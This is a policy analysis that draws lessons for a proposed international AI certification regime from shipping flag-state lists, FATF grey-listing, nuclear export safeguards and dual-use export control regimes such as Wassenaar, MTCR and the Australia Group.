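Every merchant ship needs a flag state, a country that registers it and takes responsibility for its safety. Owners can choose among many countries, and some registries compete for them with low fees and light checks. The AI proposal is meant to prevent the same race to the bottom.

The IMO, also a UN agency, writes the main safety and pollution conventions for shipping. Since 2016 its members have had to accept audits of how they put those conventions into law and supervise their ships. The audits have no pass mark and produce no public ranking, so a shipowner is unlikely to lose a contract over a country's audit results.

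Ports apply more direct pressure. Whatever flag a ship flies, the country whose port it enters can send an inspector aboard and detain the ship until the crew or owner repairs serious faults. Port authorities in Europe and Canada share their results under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. They put each flag on a white, grey or black list according to its detentions over three years, provided that it has had at least 30 inspections. Their long-standing formula starts from a detention rate of 7% and then allows for chance. For a flag with N inspections:

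black limit = 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

white limit = 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

A flag with more detentions than the black limit goes on the black list, and one with fewer than the white limit goes on the white list. The black and white limits are 11.7 and 2.3 detentions for 100 inspections, and 83.8 and 56.2 for 1,000. A flag with 100 inspections is therefore blacklisted at a detention rate of 12%, and one with 1,000 at 8.4%. The blacklisting threshold is higher for the smaller sample because a few unlucky inspections can distort it.

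Blacklisting a flag raises the risk rating of every ship registered under it, including well-kept ones. Those ships are inspected more often, and ports refuse them entry more readily if inspectors repeatedly detain them. Delays are expensive, so owners of good ships have a reason to leave a bad registry, which then loses their fees. Unlike an ICAO or IMO audit, the black list is based on inspections of the ships themselves. However, it measures the condition of ships that call at these ports, not how many accidents a flag's fleet has.

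The system fails when a ship has no real flag state. Hundreds of ageing tankers with hidden owners and doubtful insurance, known as the shadow fleet, carry sanctioned oil, much of it Russian or Iranian. When large registries removed sanctioned tankers, many moved to smaller registries, and some began to claim flags they had no right to use. In December 2025, American forces seized the tanker Skipper off Venezuela. It was flying the flag of Guyana, whose maritime authority said it had never registered the ship.

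Auditing Guyana would not have improved the Skipper. Blacklisting works on owners who want to trade in the ports of the countries that keep the lists, but it has little effect on a tanker that avoids those ports. Sanctions had already pushed the shadow fleet's customers into a separate market. If AI rules excluded enough buyers and sellers, they too could trade with one another without needing a certificate.

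### Finance: from evaluation to the grey list

The FATF most resembles the proposed IAIO, because a single organisation writes the standard, oversees the evaluations and publishes the list. The G7 countries founded it in 1989. Its standard consists of 40 Recommendations on matters such as checking customers' identities, reporting suspicious transactions and making money laundering a crime. Together with nine regional bodies, it covers more than 200 jurisdictions.

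*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how governments usually evaluate one another. A team of about five experts from other countries studies a country's laws and then visits for about ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, the full membership debates the report and decides the final wording and ratings.

The evaluators give two sets of marks. Forty ratings for "technical compliance" show whether the country has the right laws and institutions, and eleven ratings for "effectiveness" show whether they produce results. FATF (2022), in a stocktaking report on its fourth round of evaluations, listed the results that could lead to a further review:

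- 20 or more of the 40 technical ratings are in the two lower grades, "partially compliant" and "non-compliant".
- At least three of six basic Recommendations have one of those grades.
- Nine or more of the eleven effectiveness ratings are low or moderate, with at least two of them low.
- Six or more of the effectiveness ratings are low.

A member can also nominate a country for review, and a country can face review if it refuses to take part or to publish its results promptly. Countries under review that agree to a plan to fix their problems go on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". The black list is for countries with more serious failings, and the FATF can ask its members to take countermeasures against them.

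Côte d'Ivoire went through the whole process in two years. The FATF put it on the grey list in October 2024 and agreed a plan with it covering areas including bank supervision, investigations and access to company-ownership information. In June 2026 the FATF decided the country had substantially completed the plan. Assessors then visited to check that the reforms were working, and the FATF removed it from the list on 30 October, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

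Three other countries left the grey list that day and none joined, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). This cut the list to 18 countries, from the 22 in the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), published in June. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar remained on the black list. The FATF asked for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and for stricter checks on business with Myanmar.

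### Why banks react to a list that forbids nothing

Grey-listing does not forbid any transaction. American banks do not have to apply stricter checks to every customer linked to a grey-listed country, according to the National Law Review. They must weigh the risk, which depends partly on how well the country supervises its own banks.

Many banks build the FATF's list into their software. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that compliance systems sort countries by risk and that banks usually update them when the FATF publishes its decision. An employee may then have to examine a payment that the software would otherwise have approved in seconds. This takes time and costs money, and a large bank may decide that a small bank in the listed country is no longer worth having as a customer. Private companies therefore impose most of the penalty, and no government has to vote for it.

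Fear of a listing can also help reformers. La Trobe University's *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) found that business and civil-society groups in some countries had used the threat of economic damage to press their governments to comply. That pressure depends on how much damage people expect from a listing, and they may expect more than it causes.

### What a listing costs

The most cited estimate comes from an International Monetary Fund working paper. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which the FATF had grey-listed. The difficulty was that countries on the list often have other problems that put investors off. The authors had 2,842 variables that might account for such differences, far too many for an ordinary regression, so they used a machine-learning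 method called double-selection lasso:

1. An algorithm picks the variables that best predict a country's capital inflows.
2. It then picks the variables that best predict whether the country is on the grey list.
3. A regression compares inflows with and without a listing, holding constant every variable picked in either step.

The estimated fall in capital inflows was 7.6% of quarterly GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, that means $1.9 billion less foreign money per quarter around the time of the listing.

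The estimate also depends on how long a listing's effect is assumed to last. The main result covers the period from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. The estimated fall was 4.8% with one quarter on either side and 8.2% with four. Only 0.7% of the observations involved a listing, so a few listings strongly influenced the result. Kida and Paetzold tried three ways of giving those listings more weight and got falls of 6.3% to 7.5%.

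Earlier studies reviewed in the same paper had mostly found smaller effects. One examined 38 tax havens and found little systematic effect on bank flows. Another, covering 126 countries, found more money leaving listed countries but no significant change in money coming in. A study of international payment messages found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments, with no consistent change in the number they sent.

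Lagarda and Verastegui, in a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, used a larger sample than Kida and Paetzold and found a smaller effect. They studied 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed, with data up to 2024 for some measures. They used the same lasso method as Kida and Paetzold, along with a more flexible machine-learning method and a test for a sudden break in the trend when the FATF published its list. They found that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For the country in the example, that is roughly $325 million to $650 million per quarter.

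The two papers do not establish why their estimates differ so much. One likely reason is that the later study compares countries within the same quarter, so a worldwide shock in that quarter is less likely to look like an effect of listing. The study still relies on statistical controls, because the FATF does not choose which countries to list at random. Its data also leave out money that moves through informal dealers or digital currencies, so some of the measured fall in inflows may be money that arrived through those channels instead.

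Recorded inflows probably did fall, and the smaller estimate is the safer one to use. The later study also found that capital inflows fell about twice as much in emerging and developing economies as in advanced ones. After a country left the list, only 40% to 70% of the effect reversed, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. If a country lost its AI certificate for a year, its foreign customers might likewise sign long contracts elsewhere.

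### Better laws, less certain results

The FATF reported that satisfactory technical compliance rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% by its 2022 stocktaking, which covered 120 of 205 jurisdictions. This is strong evidence that evaluations and lists can get governments to pass laws, although the FATF revised both its standard and its methods between those years. By 2022 it had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions with serious weaknesses, of which more than 60 had made the required changes and left the process.

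Effectiveness was much lower, at 21%. FATF members reached 43%, and other countries 14%. On company ownership, which matters because launderers hide behind anonymous firms, 52% of jurisdictions had adequate laws but only 9% were substantially effective. Supervision of banks and other businesses was effective in 10% of jurisdictions.

Part of the gap exists because the FATF updated the technical ratings when countries improved after their evaluations, but took the effectiveness ratings from the original reports. A country that passed a law in 2017 and began to enforce it in 2019 could get credit for the law but not for enforcing it. The gap is too large for this to explain all of it, and the FATF itself complained of a "tick box" approach to new laws.

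Some countries also appeared to leave their preparation until shortly before the evaluation. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished their assessment of money-laundering risks in the year before the evaluators arrived. More than half of the countries had never done one before. An AI certifier could see the same pattern, with countries founding regulators and adopting testing rules just before their first audit.

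Even a good effectiveness rating does not show that criminals launder less money. Nobody has a reliable count of laundered money, so evaluators judge outcomes such as prosecutions, confiscations and the quality of supervision. Lagarda and Verastegui likewise note that they measure how banks and investors respond to a listing, not whether crime falls. The FATF has shown that a list can change laws and move capital, but nobody knows whether it has reduced money laundering.

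The poorest countries have the most trouble meeting the FATF's standard. Its president said in October 2026 that 84% of assessed outcomes in the least developed countries had the lowest effectiveness rating, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. These governments may lack the money and trained staff to improve quickly, and a listing can make both scarcer.

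### Russia and other powerful states

A country's influence also matters. The FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia lost its say in the organisation but was not put on its grey list or black list. The suspension was a response to the war, not to a new finding about Russian banks or regulators.

Ukraine urged the FATF to blacklist Russia, which would have put far more pressure on banks outside the West. In October 2024, China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among the countries that rejected the proposal, according to a Reuters report cited by AML Intelligence. South Africa was itself on the grey list at the time. The FATF decides by consensus, so a few determined members can block a decision. In February 2026, the FATF (2026) confirmed that Russia's suspension still stood.

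By then the European Union had acted alone, putting Russia on its own list of high-risk countries in December 2025. The listing took effect on 29 January 2026 and obliges European banks to apply stricter checks, according to Finance.ua's *ЄС визнав росію країною з високим ризиком відмивання коштів* (2026). A large market can act on its own when an international body is deadlocked, but its list then looks like one side's foreign policy, and countries outside that market can ignore it.

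The FATF may have protected its list by refusing to use it as a weapon in a war, or countries friendly to Russia may have shielded it from a listing that it deserved on technical grounds. The public record does not settle which, and that uncertainty is damaging because a list is useful only if people believe that the same facts would produce the same result for any country.

Russia was once on an earlier FATF blacklist, where it stayed until 2002, and it joined the organisation in 2003 after reforms (Interfax, 2025). Membership does not fully protect a country, since the FATF has grey-listed Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa while they were members. But no G7 country has ever been on either list, and none of the 18 countries on the grey list in November 2026 is a member in its own right.

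This is partly because rich countries usually have stronger regulators and so get better ratings. But they also have failings. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying the owners of companies, although its other ratings were good enough to avoid the triggers. The FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and plans to publish it in December. In 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners, so the evaluation will be a good test of how strictly the FATF judges its most powerful member.

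Aviation has a somewhat better record. The FAA has downgraded Israel, India and Mexico, even though all three had close ties with the United States. In 2022 both ICAO and the FAA found against Russia after it registered leased foreign aircraft that were still registered abroad. The breach was easy to prove because an aircraft may have only one registration at a time. However, the FAA's downgrade had almost no effect on Russia, since the two countries had already closed their airspace to each other's airlines.

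### How much of this AI already has

All three regimes set standards long before they published lists of how well countries complied. Governments agreed the basic rules of civil aviation in 1944, and ICAO's audits became mandatory 55 years later. The FATF issued its first Recommendations in 1990 and its first blacklist in 2000. AI has no such standard. Few governments have binding rules, and those of the EU and South Korea use different thresholds. A certifier that started now would have to write the standard while enforcing it, and countries that failed could reasonably say the rules were not ready.

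Failures in aviation and shipping are also hard to hide. Investigators study the wreckage of an aircraft, and a port inspector can see a corroded hull. Successful money laundering leaves no victim who reports it, so the FATF has to judge procedures. AI is somewhere in between. Some accidents and misuse become public, but if a regulator lets a company skip a test for dangerous capabilities, nothing visible happens until somebody uses them. Few countries have a reliable system for reporting AI incidents or near misses. For now, an AI certifier would have to work much as the FATF does, with the same risk of rewarding good paperwork.

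AI is most likely to meet the last condition, that private firms respond to a listing. Chip makers and large cloud companies already screen customers by country to comply with American export rules, and they could add a certifier's list to their software, as banks did. There are also few of them, so they are easier to supervise than thousands of banks.

Chip makers would have less reason than banks to act on a mere warning. A global bank loses little by dropping a few clients in a small country, while a mistake there could bring a large fine at home. A chip maker that refused a big buyer might lose billions of dollars in sales, so it would probably keep selling until the law required it to stop. A grey list for AI would therefore need legal force, which the Financial Action Task Force's grey list has never needed.

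## Nuclear exports conditioned on safeguards

A government that wants to buy a foreign reactor must normally accept international inspection first. Exporting countries back this condition with law, and should deny the export licence if the government refuses. According to Strulak's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1993), suppliers first asked for such guarantees in the 1950s, which makes this the oldest case of exporters selling only to countries that accept outside inspection.

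### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. They promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections, known as safeguards, by the IAEA. In return, the treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and provides for help with it. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never have, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

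The treaty also bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a state without recognised nuclear-weapon status unless the material involved is under safeguards. But the treaty did not list the equipment covered. It also did not require safeguards on anything else the buyer owned, so a country outside the treaty could import an inspected reactor while running another without inspection.

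A group of exporters within the treaty, the Zangger Committee, began meeting in 1971 to write the missing list. They published it in 1974 as the "trigger list", because exporting anything on it triggers the demand for safeguards. Suppliers still use a version of it in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *guidelines part 1*, which covers reactors, fuel-fabrication plants, heavy-water plants and plants for enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both can produce material for reactor fuel or for the core of a bomb.

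### What the inspectors count

Safeguards rest on bookkeeping. A plant's operator declares how much nuclear material it holds, and IAEA inspectors check the declaration with their own measurements, seals and cameras. For each accounting period they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

A plant that starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 300 kg and ends with 398 kg has 2 kg unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, so a 2 kg gap would need an explanation but would not be cause for alarm.

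The method works less well at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors there have to rely more on cameras and seals. The accounts also don't cover material that a government never declared, which turned out to be the larger problem.

### The suppliers' group

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water (Arms Control Association, *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?*, 2026). India had promised Canada it would use the reactor peacefully, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. The next year, seven supplier countries began meeting in London. They included the United States, the Soviet Union and France, which had not joined the NPT and so was not bound by the Zangger Committee's list. The guidelines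 they published in 1978 closed the loophole India had used by requiring buyers to rule out nuclear explosives of any kind.

The London group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), one of the four supplier regimes, which now has 48 member governments. Members adopt guidelines by consensus and exchange information, according to the IAEA's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, but the group cannot punish anyone.

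Members also notify one another when they refuse to license a dual-use export. Suppose Germany refuses to license the sale of a machine tool to a suspicious buyer, who then tries a Swiss manufacturer. Under the no-undercut rule, Switzerland should consult Germany before approving essentially the same sale, though it may still approve it afterwards. The rule helps members learn the information behind a refusal and reduces the risk that a cautious government hands business to a competitor.

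### What Iraq changed

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret enrichment programme at other sites. Iraq had bought much of the equipment from Western firms, including machine tools and special steels that were not on the trigger list because they have many ordinary uses.

The suppliers met in The Hague in March 1991 for the first time since 1978. They acknowledged they had no agreed controls on dual-use goods and set up a working group to write some, according to *Pages 10-12 from FCO 177-95* (2023), a summary of British Foreign Office papers. A year later in Warsaw, 27 countries agreed on guidelines and a list of about 65 dual-use items. A British minister told Parliament that the countries meant to apply the new controls by the end of 1992, as Hansard's *HC Deb 15 July 1992 vol 211 c735W* (1992)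 records.

The Warsaw meeting also made supply conditional on full-scope safeguards, which are inspections of all nuclear material in a country, not only of the items supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992) applied the condition to all significant new nuclear exports to states without recognised nuclear-weapon status. Such a state could no longer buy one inspected reactor while keeping another closed to inspectors.

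Requiring full-scope safeguards as a condition of export would not have stopped Iraq, which had already accepted them and hidden its programme from inspectors. The secret programme revived the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the export condition the group then adopted mattered more for India, Pakistan and Israel, which had not accepted full-scope safeguards. The Additional Protocol of 1997 addressed the problem of hidden sites. This voluntary agreement gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including undeclared ones.

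In 2011 the group went further for enrichment and reprocessing technology. The revised guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), say that a supplier should sell it only to a country that:

- belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it;
- is not under consideration by the IAEA's board for a serious breach of its safeguards agreement;
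- has effective export controls of its own and follows the group's guidelines;
- has given the supplier assurances on peaceful use, permanent safeguards and resale;
- meets agreed standards of physical security and nuclear safety;
- has an Additional Protocol in force or, until then, safeguards arrangements with the IAEA that include a regional system of accounting for nuclear material.

These guidelines are the closest the nuclear trade comes to jurisdictional certification. The criteria are public, most concern the country rather than the company buying the equipment, and an international body supplies part of the evidence. However, each supplier, rather than an outside certifier, decides whether the buyer qualifies, and the guidelines let it add its own conditions.

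### American agreements with individual buyers

The United States sets its additional conditions in bilateral treaties known as 123 agreements, after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. American firms can export reactors or fuel to a country only if the United States has such an agreement with it. The United States has 26 of these agreements, covering 50 countries, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026).

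The Act requires most buyers to accept full-scope safeguards, provide physical security and promise not to use American supplies for explosives or any military purpose. They need American consent to resell what they receive, or to enrich or reprocess American material. If a buyer tests a bomb or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the goods back.

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates accepted stricter terms, giving up enrichment and reprocessing and agreeing to adopt the Additional Protocol. Mint's *Donald Trump’s Saudi deal risks nuclear proliferation* notes that American officials called this a "gold standard", and that the country's four reactors now supply a quarter of its electricity. But the agreement entitles the Emirates to ask for new terms if another Middle Eastern country gets a better deal.

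Saudi Arabia may have done so. It signed a 30-year agreement with the United States on 22 July 2026 that neither bans enrichment nor requires the Additional Protocol. The two governments would spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. Any enrichment would start below 5% and could reach 20% after further approval, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). Weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to about 90%, but reaching 20% takes most of the enrichment work needed to get there.

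A separate bilateral agreement provides for extra inspections, but only at sites where the two countries cooperate. The Arms Control Association, which is campaigning against the deal, objects in *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) that inspectors would have no guaranteed access to undeclared sites or to centrifuge laboratories that hold no nuclear material. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, has called the inspection provisions satisfactory, according to WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. The deal also appears to meet the NSG's basic condition, since Saudi Arabia already has a full-scope safeguards agreement. The United States would conflict with the NSG's guidelines if it later supplied an enrichment plant to a country without an Additional Protocol.

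As of 3 December 2026 the agreement was not in force. The 90-day review period ends in mid-December, and the two governments can then complete the deal by exchanging diplomatic letters unless both houses of Congress pass a resolution to block it, which President Trump could veto. Trump has also said that Saudi Arabia must first recognise Israel, a condition the agreement does not contain. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) says the agreement will probably take effect, but that the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, could make it hard to carry out.

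Saudi Arabia had long said that it could buy nuclear technology from China or Russia, according to Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), and Secretary of State Marco Rubio has defended the US deal as a way to prevent that. Chip exporters could face the same threat once a rival can supply a good enough chip without conditions.

### India, Pakistan and the Khan network

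In September 2008 the suppliers exempted India from the full-scope condition, even though they had first organised in response to India. It had still not joined the NPT and had tested more bombs in 1998. The United States wanted India as a partner and pressed for the exemption. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others had reservations, and any of them could have blocked it because the group works by consensus, but none did after three days of intense American diplomacy.

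In return, India promised to maintain its moratorium on tests and to place 14 of its 22 reactors under permanent safeguards. Supporters could fairly say that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before. Critics replied that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons. India had received most of the NPT's trade benefits without joining the treaty. It still has no seat in the group. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that India's and Pakistan's applications were rejected because neither country belongs to the NPT.

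China has supplied reactors to Pakistan without seeking an exemption. When it joined the suppliers' group in 2004, it was already committed to building a second power reactor at Chashma, and the full-scope condition does not apply to agreements made before a country joins. China then supplied four more reactors and began work on a fifth. It argued that older agreements covered the first of these additional sales, but the United States disputed this because China had not mentioned them when it joined. IAEA safeguards cover the reactors but not Pakistan's weapons plants. The other members protested, but they had no court to take the dispute to, and none was willing to expel China.

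A. Q. Khan's network avoided the suppliers' governments. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme with parts from European firms. His associates later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A Malaysian factory had made the parts, and the network had arranged the trade through Dubai. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the NSG, and neither had strong export controls. In 2004 the UN Security Council responded by requiring every state to adopt such controls.

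### Whether the conditions slowed the spread

President Kennedy feared in the 1960s that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so, but nine have them today. The Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins ‘Plan C’ for nonproliferation* calls this a success for American policy, but much of the policy it describes did not involve conditions on trade. For example, Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme. Alliances probably mattered too, because a country under American protection has less need for its own nuclear weapons.

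The timing makes it even harder to credit the 1992 rule. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil agreed to full-scope safeguards that December, four months before the Warsaw meeting. Some suppliers, including the United States, already required full-scope safeguards under national law, and those laws may have influenced these decisions. But all three countries were also going through large political changes at home.

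A more basic objection is that civil nuclear trade may have spread the ability to make weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, tested this in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) with data on some 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements. Countries that received civil help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire weapons, especially if they faced military threats. Civil projects train engineers and make a bomb look more achievable. But governments that already want a bomb may seek civil help, and statistical controls can only partly separate the two explanations.

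Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) blamed proliferation on a much narrower class of exports: weapon designs, bomb-grade material and help with enrichment or reprocessing plants. If he is right, suppliers can sell ordinary reactors fairly safely as long as they withhold those items. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) supports this more hopeful view. Miller found that nuclear power programmes increase a country's technical capacity, but also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions.

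Supply controls also have a technical limit. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp showed that small teams in several countries had developed simple centrifuges largely by themselves. Such a team does not need to buy the items on a trigger list.

None of these studies isolates the effect of requiring full-scope safeguards. Together they make it plausible that suppliers delayed some programmes by withholding the most sensitive technology, and that inspections made cheating riskier. They do not show that the requirement stopped a determined government.

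### Four differences from AI

A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure, and when someone removes either from a declared store, less remains. Counting chips does not show what the chips computed. Model weights are even harder to track, because a thief can copy them and leave the original file intact, so an inventory check would not detect the theft.

The NPT also forbids a clearly defined act, acquiring a nuclear explosive. Even that definition had to be clarified after India's "peaceful" test, and the arguments over Saudi enrichment concern steps short of acquiring an explosive. AI has no equivalent line, because no threshold for training computation marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous. An export official can look up whether a buyer has a safeguards agreement in force, but would have to judge whether a country regulates AI adequately.

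The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer nuclear-armed states, and they cooperated on this through most of the Cold War. Eliza Gheorghe argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that such cooperation largely determines whether controls work, because buyers can otherwise play rival suppliers off against each other. The nuclear rules also left the two powers' own arsenals alone, whereas under certification the leading AI countries would be asked to accept limits on their own companies while competing for the lead.

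Finally, the nuclear suppliers already had an inspector, the IAEA, which was founded in 1957. By 1992 it had decades of experience and safeguards agreements with most of the suppliers' customers, so the suppliers only had to make those agreements a condition of export. A government that wanted to adopt the same rule for AI chips today would have no equivalent agreement to require of its customers.

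## Dual-use control lists agreed among suppliers

Under most international export controls, the exporting states only agree on which goods need a licence. They do not require a buyer's country to accept inspectors or pass any particular law. The Cold War version of this system had named targets and gave every member a veto over sales. Its successor has neither, and since 2022 its members have struggled to agree on new controls for advanced technology.

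### CoCom and the Toshiba machines

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military and industrial technology from the Soviet bloc. They later extended the controls to China. CoCom was based on a private understanding rather than a treaty, and it had 17 members by the time it ended.

The committee kept three lists, covering nuclear goods, munitions, and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and semiconductors. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a target country had to ask the others for an exception. Any member could block the sale unless the item was one of the less sensitive ones. European governments complained that American officials used this power to delay European firms' sales while approving similar American ones.

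The veto worked only if governments knew what their firms were selling. CoCom had a staff of 14 in the 1980s and could not inspect factories or punish anyone. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled machines for milling ship propellers. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model that the rules allowed. No other government could veto the sale, because nobody had asked for an exception. CoCom learned of the sale in 1985 from an employee of a trading company involved in it.

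American officials said the machines made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track. The submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, so the extent of the damage from the sale is disputed. Japan tightened its export law, and in 1988 the US Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. CoCom could not impose penalties itself, but the United States could close its large market to offending companies.

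Once the Soviet Union had collapsed, the members wanted to bring Russia into world trade. They dissolved CoCom in March 1994.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement began in July 1996 as CoCom's successor. Thirty-three states founded it, and it now has 42 members, according to the *General Debate Statement* (2026) by Molnár, who heads its secretariat. It covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. It has no named target, and its stated purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms anywhere.

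NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that the arrangement's members decide by consensus. Any member can therefore keep an item off the common list, but none can veto another's sale. If France refuses to license a sale and Italy later approves essentially the same one, Italy should report its approval afterwards. The no-undercut rule among nuclear suppliers is stricter, because under it Italy should consult France before approving the sale.

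A country that wants to join must make or export arms or sensitive equipment, have effective export controls and follow the main non-proliferation agreements. Every existing member must also agree to admit the country. This process amounts to an assessment of the country's export law, but membership gives a country a say over the list but no right to buy the items on it. Russia has been a member from the start, yet EU sanctions forbid selling it anything on the EU's dual-use list.

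China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) reports that China views the arrangement as hostile and humiliating, and that exclusion has driven its efforts to become self-reliant in defence technology. China would have had reasons to build its own weapons industry anyway, so it is hard to say how much exclusion contributed.

Before adding a dual-use item, members are supposed to consider whether buyers can get it from non-members, whether governments can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another regime already controls it. AI chips do well on these criteria because governments can specify them by total processing performance (TPP) and few companies make them. A published model does badly because buyers can download it from anywhere without going through an exporter.

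### Missiles, chemicals and biological agents

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the G7 countries set up in 1987, places stricter controls on more capable items. Members should normally refuse to export rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km, and should never export factories for making them. They review exports of less capable systems and most components case by case.

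The MTCR also shows that a threshold can remain in force after it no longer fits its purpose. Its thresholds were meant for missiles that could deliver a nuclear warhead, but they also covered large surveillance drones, which the United States wanted to sell. China, outside the regime, was already selling armed drones to countries that Washington had turned down. In 2020 the United States decided on its own to treat drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as less sensitive. A training threshold for AI models could come under the same commercial pressure.

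The Australia Group formed in 1985 after Iraq made chemical weapons with ingredients bought partly from Western firms. Its members agree on common lists of chemicals, biological agents and equipment, but each member makes its own licensing decisions. Non-members can also adopt the lists. In 2025 Albania and Montenegro formally declared that they would follow the group's rules, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015, according to the Australia Group (2026). An AI regime could similarly let countries adopt its rules without giving them a vote, although a declaration does not guarantee compliance.

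| Regime | Began | Members | Who decides on a sale | Russia's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949 (ended 1994) | 17 at the end | The exporter's government, subject to the others' veto | Target, as part of the Soviet Union |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 countries and the EU | The exporter's government | Outside |
| MTCR | 1987 | 35 | The exporter's government | Member |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 | The exporter's government | Member |

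The Australia Group can still tighten its lists. It used to control machines that build DNA and RNA chains of more than 1,500 units, and it recently lowered that threshold to 500, as National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes. Members discussed the benefits and risks of AI at their June 2026 meeting in Paris but announced no controls on it.

### How encryption controls loosened

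Regimes built for machine tools and chemicals have also tried to control software, and encryption is the longest-running case. Encryption scrambles data with a secret key. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. For much of the 1990s, American companies could readily export products with 40-bit keys, but generally not the 128-bit versions they sold at home.

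Faster computers made the exportable versions nearly useless. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a code-breaking machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key would take about 12 seconds.

Stronger encryption spread abroad anyway. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free email encryption program, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. His supporters later published PGP's source code as printed books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the software.

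Software companies complained of losing sales to foreign competitors. In 1998 Wassenaar's members stopped controlling encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits and raised the limit to 64 bits for mass-market products. From January 2000 the United States let its firms export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review. Wassenaar's members dropped the 64-bit limit that December. Encryption is still on their list, but exemptions cover most ordinary products.

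### The 2013 control on intrusion software

Intrusion software gets past the defences of a computer or phone to extract data or change how the device works. In December 2013 Wassenaar's members agreed to control the systems for creating, delivering and operating it, and the technology for developing it, because Western companies were selling spyware to governments that abused human rights. They left the intrusion software itself off the list because otherwise a traveller with an infected laptop might have been exporting a controlled item.

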